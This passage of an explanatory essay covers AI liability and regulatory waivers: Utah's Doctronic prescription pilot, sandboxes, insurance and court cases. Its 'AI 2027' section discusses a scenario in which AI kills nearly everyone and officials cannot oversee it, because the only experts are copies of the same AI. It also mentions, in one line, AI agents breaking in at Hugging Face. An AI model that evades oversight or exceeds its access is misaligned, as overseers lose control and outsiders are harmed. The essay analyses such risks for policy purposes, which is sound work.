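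The state kept some power. Doctronic is protected only while it follows the contract, and the office can end the arrangement at any time for any reason. Every month the company must report how many renewals the program accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints or harm it knows of. It must also supply a random sample of cases. Patients must be told that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state.

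### Who pays if a renewal harms someone?

The contract leaves patients free to sue Doctronic, and the company must cover any claims against the two state agencies. Doctronic must have adequate "financial resources", but the contract sets no minimum amount of insurance. Company officials told Medical Economics (2026) that Doctronic bought a malpractice policy that explicitly covers the AI system.

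Such a policy may pay less than it appears to. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises a commentary by the law professor Michelle Mello, who noticed that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm from its products. A liability insurer generally pays what its client legally owes, so if a court upheld the disclaimer, the patient might get nothing. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello said that courts have not settled who is responsible for such errors, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

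The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides later listed changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among the state's improvements to the pilot. They also listed better health records, which the original waiver had not required Doctronic to give patients. Both changes are sensible, but the state could have written them into the contract before the first patient used the program.

Federal law is a separate problem because Utah cannot waive it. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the program meets the definition of a medical device under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Its inaction works like a second waiver, but unlike Utah's, it has no conditions, reporting requirements or end date.

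### What the first five months showed

Doctronic's pilot has to pass through three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors review every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 they review every renewal afterwards. They then review a sample of 5 to 10 per cent each month. Seven months after its launch in January 2026, the pilot was still in phase one.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* covers the pilot's first five months. Out of 100 typical requests, the program recommended renewing 72. Doctors agreed with about 66 of these and wanted more information on the other six. The program passed the other 28 requests to a doctor, who found this appropriate in about 19 cases and too cautious in nine.

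A second doctor reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information. At least one of the two found 97 per cent of the renewals the program had recommended appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The higher figure is less informative than it looks, because one doctor's approval was enough.

Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the program's conclusions using information the program had gathered. They could spot a bad conclusion but might not notice a question the program should have asked. The state has since started an independent review.

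Three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. This is reassuring about the program and a doctor working together, but it is much weaker evidence about the program alone, because a doctor could still block each mistake. The numbers are also small. Even if 250 unsupervised renewals caused no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could plausibly be as high as 1.2 per cent.

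The contract lists what Doctronic must measure but sets no minimum score. Utah was stricter with Legion Health, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the AI to reach more than 98 per cent agreement with doctors on its first 250 decisions and more than 99 per cent on the next 1,000. Doctronic's rates of 91 and 97 per cent would both fail that test. The companies may count disagreement differently, but a required score at least gives the public a standard to hold the state to.

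Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check 10 per cent of cases in phase two, but the contract requires a review of all 1,000. The director of the AI office can amend the plan in writing, so the requirement may have changed, or the article may be wrong. If it has changed, doctors would not review nine-tenths of the cases in phase two, which is the first phase where the program acts before anyone checks it.

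### The doctors who found out later

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. It had learned of the agreement only once the system was live, more than ten weeks after the state signed it. The board argued that every refill is a chance to adjust a dose or notice a new problem, and that patients who miss these checks may spend years on the wrong treatment.

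The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials answered that several medical professionals had examined the plan and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They also complained that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting.

The state's answer was reasonable for phase one, but the board was mainly worried about what would follow. In Bovens's terms, the board was a forum that could ask questions but impose no consequences, while the office that could cancel the pilot had also approved it. An office that has approved a project has some reason to want it to succeed, even without a financial interest. The state has since set up a working group with the board and asked for its help with about 40 new proposals.

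Utah approved three more health pilots in October 2026. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they could eventually let AI provide care plans and medication without human review. The pilots include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and this time the state involved outside evaluators from the start, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026).

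A draft law of 24 November would replace case-by-case contracts with general rules. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft sorts clinical AI by whether a licensed professional decides before the system acts. A review counts as meaningful only if the professional evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches the patient. The company would be held responsible as a health provider and could still face malpractice claims. If the legislature passes the law in 2027, it would again be clear who is responsible, which the first waiver left unclear.

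### Europe's sandboxes and the proposed SANDBOX Act

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised scheme in which chosen firms may test products with some rules relaxed. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires member states to set them up. Under Article 57, a firm agrees on a test plan with the national authority. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it will not be fined for breaking the AI Act, but it remains liable for any damage to other people.

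This is among the mildest forms of waiver, because the rules still apply and a victim can still cite them. But the authority that should investigate the company also helps to design the test. If its guidance is bad, it may have to criticise itself, as the Texas utility commission would have had to do over its own price order.

US Senator Ted Cruz proposed a broader scheme, the SANDBOX Act, on 10 September 2025, and the bill (U.S. Senate, *S. 2750*, 2025) went to the commerce committee. It would let companies ask the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy for relief from federal rules that impede an AI product. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*, applicants would have to describe foreseeable risks and how they will reduce them, tell the public that they are in the sandbox, and notify regulators of any harm within 72 hours.

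| | Utah and Doctronic | EU AI Act, Article 57 | SANDBOX Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule waived | Licence to renew prescriptions; some rules on telehealth and professional conduct | None, but no fines under the Act for good-faith participants | Federal rules, case by case |
| Liability kept | Yes, patients can sue | Yes, for damage to others | Existing laws still apply, according to Cruz |
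| Data published | Contract and a summary of results | Authorities' annual reports; a company's final report only if it and the authority agree | Who takes part; annual report to Congress |
| End date | 12 months, plus one extension of up to 12 | Set in each test plan | Two years, renewable up to ten |
| Who can revoke | The AI office or the company, at any time | The national authority, if nobody can reduce a serious risk | The White House office would manage the waivers |

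According to IAPP's *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership*, Cruz said that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that judges already apply consumer protection and negligence law to AI. Those general laws still apply, but a victim often proves negligence by showing that a company broke a specific safety rule. If the government has waived that rule, the victim can still sue but loses her easiest argument. A waiver could prevent this by stating which standard replaces the rule.

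Ten years is also a long time for a test, because a company can build its business around the exemption, which makes ending it more expensive each year. The first chicken plants to get waivers, in 2014, never had to return to the lower speed, and twelve years later the government proposed the higher speed for all plants. Utah's two-year total limit forces the state to decide sooner.

LegisLetter's *S. 2750* notes that some of the bill's deadlines are as short as 90 days and that the programme would end after 12 years. By May 2026 the bill had not advanced since its introduction.

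### Do waivers produce useful evidence?

The best argument for waivers is that some facts can be learned only in real use. A simulation cannot show whether patients photograph the wrong bottle or forget to mention a drug they bought elsewhere. A ban on unlicensed prescribing also prevents anyone from collecting the evidence that could justify changing it.

Delay can also harm patients. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and a patient who can't get an appointment may run out of blood pressure tablets. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failing to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and attributed about 30 per cent of the problem to trouble getting a prescription. But he included people who cannot afford their drugs, and faster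 renewals do not help them.

Whether waivers produce this evidence depends on their terms. Utah had safety reports within months, faster than most laws allow. But its office admitted it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. A high rate of agreement with doctors does not show that more patients took their medicine or stayed out of hospital. To find out, the state could offer the program to a random half of the patients who apply and compare the two groups a year later.

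Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, objects to an approach in which companies choose their own benchmarks, deploy first and promise to study the results later. He would prefer a national licence for medical AI, much like a doctor's, with competence tests before use and monitoring afterwards. His criticism fits the contract with Doctronic better than the later one with Legion Health, where the state set the pass mark. A national test would also need evidence of which scores predict safe treatment, and supervised pilots are one way to get it.

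The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* cites more than 50 countries with sandboxes for financial technology. This shows that sandboxes are popular with governments, but it is not evidence that they work. In *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020), Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found that British companies that entered a sandbox later raised about 15 per cent more capital than similar companies that did not. This is good evidence that sandboxes help start-ups. But investors may simply value a regulator's attention, and the study did not measure whether customers got safer or better products.

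The study of workers at the meat plants was not published until more than ten years after the first waivers, and the government stopped collecting the safety data two months later. A waiver is more likely to yield evidence if it expires automatically unless the company has delivered the data.

### The robot zones of "AI 2027"

"AI 2027", a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes much broader waivers. Once AI systems far surpass people, the American and Chinese governments create special economic zones where a robot economy can grow without the usual red tape. AI systems design the robots, and converted car factories build them, soon about a million a month. In the worse of the scenario's two endings, the robot economy has outgrown the zones by 2030, and the AI kills nearly everyone. The scenario is a forecast about systems nobody has built,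 so it isn't evidence, but we can compare its assumptions with how waivers have worked so far.

The scenario assumes that governments would lift many rules at once. Utah's contract covers one task and a fixed list of drugs, and Cruz's bill stalled in committee. These cases suggest that broad exemptions are hard to get in ordinary times, but they are weaker evidence about a race between two powers that each fear losing, which is the scenario's reason for creating the zones.

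"Red tape" also covers rules with different purposes. A government could let a company skip a two-year wait for a building permit and still make it report accidents and admit inspectors. Shenzhen, China's best-known special economic zone, attracted factories from 1980 with lower taxes and easier rules for foreign investors, but Chinese courts and officials kept their authority there. A zone that speeds up construction can still keep someone legally responsible for what is built, and in the scenario the factories still have an owner that a government could name as the responsible party.

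It is harder to find a forum that could judge the owner. Utah's officials could ask outside doctors to check Doctronic's figures, but in the scenario, officials increasingly rely on the AI systems for advice and for information about what the systems are doing. An inspector could walk through a factory without being able to tell what its machines are for, and any expert who could explain them might be another copy of the same AI.

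The power to revoke could also become worthless. If Utah cancels its pilot, patients can go back to asking a doctor for refills. But a government that depended on the zones for income and weapons would face the same difficulty as the legislature that wanted to switch off Parson's Quantity Max, and would also fear that its rival would keep going. To keep the power usable, it would have to maintain enough factories and skilled people outside the zones to manage without them, and periodically shut down part of a zone to check that it could.

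## Which laws make someone pay for an AI system's decision

The general law of compensation usually still applies when a government waives a safety rule, and it also applies where nobody has written a rule for the software. Victims can try several kinds of claim, and a single example of harm is enough to compare them.

Suppose the bakery chain authorises an AI agent to buy ingredients. The agent orders ground cinnamon from a new supplier at half the usual price, without requesting a laboratory certificate. The cinnamon contains lead. A child who eats the chain's buns every day gets lead poisoning, and the chain has to throw away stock worth £200,000.

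### Four claims over one delivery

| Claim | Who sues whom | What they must prove | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The child sues the chain, the supplier or the agent's developer | The defendant was careless, and this caused the poisoning | The defendant took reasonable care |
| Employer's liability for staff | The child sues the chain | An employee did something legally wrong at work | The agent is not an employee |
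| Product liability | The child sues the chain over the buns, the supplier over the cinnamon and perhaps the developer over the agent | The product was unsafe and caused the poisoning | The cinnamon was unsafe, but the software may not have been |
| Contract | The chain sues the supplier or the developer | The other company broke a promise | The contract excludes the loss, or the other company is bankrupt |

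In a negligence case, the family's lawyer would ask why the chain let software add a food supplier without a laboratory test, and would have a good chance of winning. The claim would be much weaker if the agent had asked for a certificate and received a convincing forgery. Under negligence law, the child would get nothing if everyone had taken reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for such cases if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that an agent harms outsiders.

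An employer normally pays for wrongs its staff commit at work, however carefully it chose and supervised them. If a human buyer had carelessly skipped the certificate, the child could sue the chain without proving that its managers did anything wrong. Software cannot be an employee, so the lawyer would have to find a careless person, such as the analyst who set the agent's permissions. A victim can therefore be worse off when a company delegates a decision to software rather than to a clerk.

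In countries where product liability is strict, it is the best claim for a child harmed by lead in a bun, because the bun is unsafe whether a person or an AI system ordered the cinnamon.

Contract law mainly decides how the companies share the loss. The chain probably could not cancel the order just because no person had approved it, since nearly all American states let electronic agents form contracts that nobody reviewed. It could demand its money back from the supplier, but software companies' terms often limit what they owe. Banks may also limit what they owe their clients. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear losses from an AI agent.

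### A chatbot's promise and a hiring program

In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. According to another page of the airline's website, the fare could not be claimed after the trip. Moffatt flew at full price and asked for the difference, but the airline refused. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

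Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives told people, "including a chatbot". The tribunal replied that this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and that a company is responsible for everything on its website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another.

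The case is well known, but it is a limited precedent. A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and the tribunal never had to decide whether contract terms could protect a company, because Air Canada relied on its terms without supplying a copy. However, a German court has since ruled similarly. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), it held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves.

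Both of those cases concerned a company's own software, but *Mobley v. Workday* is about when a supplier is liable for decisions that its customers delegate to its software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants through Workday's platform. All rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, according to Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* (2026).

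American discrimination law covers employers, their agents and employment agencies. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court did not consider Workday, the company behind the tool, an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that the company itself, rather than its software, could be an agent, because its customers had plausibly handed it their usual task of rejecting and advancing applicants.

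In 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. FMG Law reports that a June 2026 ruling also let disability claims continue, on the theory that the software may penalise employment gaps caused by illness. Lawyers at Duane Morris note that the June ruling did not settle whether Workday discriminated. Workday has argued that the age discrimination law does not protect applicants from practices that merely affect older people more, according to HR Dive. If the agency theory survives, a supplier that takes over a decision will share the legal duty for it, and one lawsuit could cover decisions at many employers.

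### California's ban on blaming the machine

Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. In California, the bakery chain could not defend itself by saying that the agent chose the cinnamon on its own.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no case in which this defence had succeeded. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the ban would also exclude relevant evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final law addresses this concern by letting defendants dispute what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it and how much of the fault was someone else's.

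The law therefore helps victims less than it may appear to. They have to prove as much as before. Developers can't argue that the AI acted by itself, but they can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do, which may work just as well in a negligence case.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. It counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats an AI system's developer as a manufacturer. Liability is strict, but a victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

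Proving a defect in an AI system could still be too hard for an ordinary person, so the directive helps in three ways:

- If her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If it fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
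- If the case is excessively difficult, for example because she would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system, she need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The company may try to rebut each presumption.

The directive also covers cases like Matthias's learning lift. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. It is normally not liable for defects that arise after the sale, unless they come from software still under its control. One defence that could prove important for AI protects a manufacturer if the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states can remove it. Courts will have to decide whether a developer can use this defence if it knew that its system might behave unexpectedly but could not have known how.

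Contracts cannot limit these rights, so a disclaimer like the one in Doctronic's terms of service would not work against an injured patient. But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. The poisoned child could claim compensation, but the chain could not recover its £200,000. Moffatt's overpriced tickets and Mobley's rejections would not qualify either, because the directive excludes purely financial losses and discrimination.

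According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the EU's new product liability rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and governments have until that date to put them into national law. In the second half of 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, while twelve other countries had drafts. Older products remain under the old law, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial update may bring them under the new one. AI developers update their models so often that this could happen to many systems.

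### What Europe withdrew and postponed

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 for claims in which the victim must prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault caused what its system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law.

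Members of the European Parliament argued over reviving AI liability rules on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, who compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger whose maker has to pay. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

Neither argument quite addresses the gap. The new product liability directive already covers AI that injures someone, just as it covers a charger that does. It does not cover cases like the summer 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because it compensates people, not companies. The AI Act relies on fines, which go to the state rather than the victim.

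Important parts of the Act also do not apply yet. The Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them, and users to assign competent people to do so. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* took effect in July and postponed them. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. An agent that buys cinnamon probably does not count as high-risk.

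Like a waiver, the delay may make it harder for victims to win compensation, because a company cannot break a rule that does not apply yet.

### A firm with less money than it can destroy

The Trump administration wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents establish how careful AI companies must be, or whether the developer or the user pays. Courts could settle both questions in time, but they cannot make a company pay more than it owns.

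Take a firm with $1 million in assets whose AI system has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 million in harm. What the firm can expect to pay is:

expected payment = probability of harm × the smaller of harm and assets

This is 1 per cent of $1 million, or $10,000, while the expected harm is $1 million. Suppose a $50,000 test would halve the risk.

| | Without the test | With the test | Saving |
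|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Firm's expected payment | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Society would gain ten times what the test costs, but an owner who looks only at money would skip it. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it can't pay for all the harm it causes. Real owners also care about their reputation and the company's survival, so many would run the test anyway. But a rich company could put a risky system in a subsidiary with few assets, and even the largest AI developers could not pay for a catastrophe. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues that the law has to change before AI companies will answer for catastrophic risks.

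### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Strict liability would help a victim when every defendant was careful, but a poor firm still could not pay more than it has. Strict liability can also give a firm less reason to take care than negligence does. Suppose the firm has $6 million and courts accept the $50,000 test as reasonable care. Under strict liability, the test lowers the firm's expected payment from $60,000 to $30,000. The $30,000 saving is less than the test costs, so the firm skips it. Under negligence, a firm that runs the test owes nothing after an accident. The test then saves the full $60,000, so the firm runs it. Negligence has this advantage only if courts know which tests to demand, which is doubtful for new kinds of AI.

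Compulsory insurance deals with the shortage of money directly. An insurer that must pay the full $100 million has to charge at least $1 million without the test and $500,000 with it, so the firm saves far more in premiums than the $50,000 it spends on the test. The insurer must be able to verify that the firm ran the test properly and estimate risks with little past data. If it charges too much, useful products disappear. A single fault in a popular AI model could also harm thousands of customers at once, whereas car crashes are mostly independent of each other.

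In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, began offering clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November such exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most customers had not checked theirs. With such an exclusion, the bakery chain might find that its policy covers food poisoning only if software did not choose the supplier. Many other policies did not mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning that this omission could lead to disputes over claims.

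People in the industry disagree about how to respond. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), John Doyle, CEO of the insurance broker Marsh, warns that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that insurers were removing AI coverage from policies faster than they were adding it. Her company sells evidence for pricing AI risks, so she has an interest in the problem, but the other reports support her claim.

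Insurers can price some narrow uses of AI. Doctronic's malpractice policy covers its prescription program, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London have backed policies for faulty AI tools since 2025. But a law that required every AI developer to insure against a $100 million loss would act as a ban unless somebody was willing to sell that much cover.

### Managers and machines as defendants

A manager usually has even less money than her firm, but personal duties still give her a reason to run the test, because she could lose her career, or in serious cases her freedom, even if the firm is bankrupt. Since 2016 British banks have had to assign their main responsibilities to named senior managers, whom regulators can fine or ban. A group of American senators wants civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants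 Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

The main danger is that a company names a responsible person who has no power to change anything, which would create a moral crumple zone by law. An EU code of practice for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models is meant to avoid this. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must say who is responsible for each risk, who supports and monitors that work, who oversees it and who provides independent assurance. They must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This reduces the problem of many hands inside a company, but it does not give victims anyone new to sue.

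The most radical proposal is to make the AI system itself a legal person that can own money and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider this for the most advanced robots, but the Commission never proposed it. There is a precedent, since companies are also legal persons. But an AI system without assets couldn't pay damages, and its owner could keep the profits while the system was held liable. The California committee's analysis quotes a similar warning from the legal scholar Michael Duffy that those who profit from AI might use such ideas to avoid liability.

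A legislature could require each AI person to hold enough money or insurance to pay its victims, but requiring the owner to provide the same money or insurance would protect them equally well. Legal personhood would help mainly when an AI agent has its own money and nobody can find its owner. Personhood is unnecessary for an ordinary business. For example, Luna's staff can claim their wages because Andon Labs is their legal employer.
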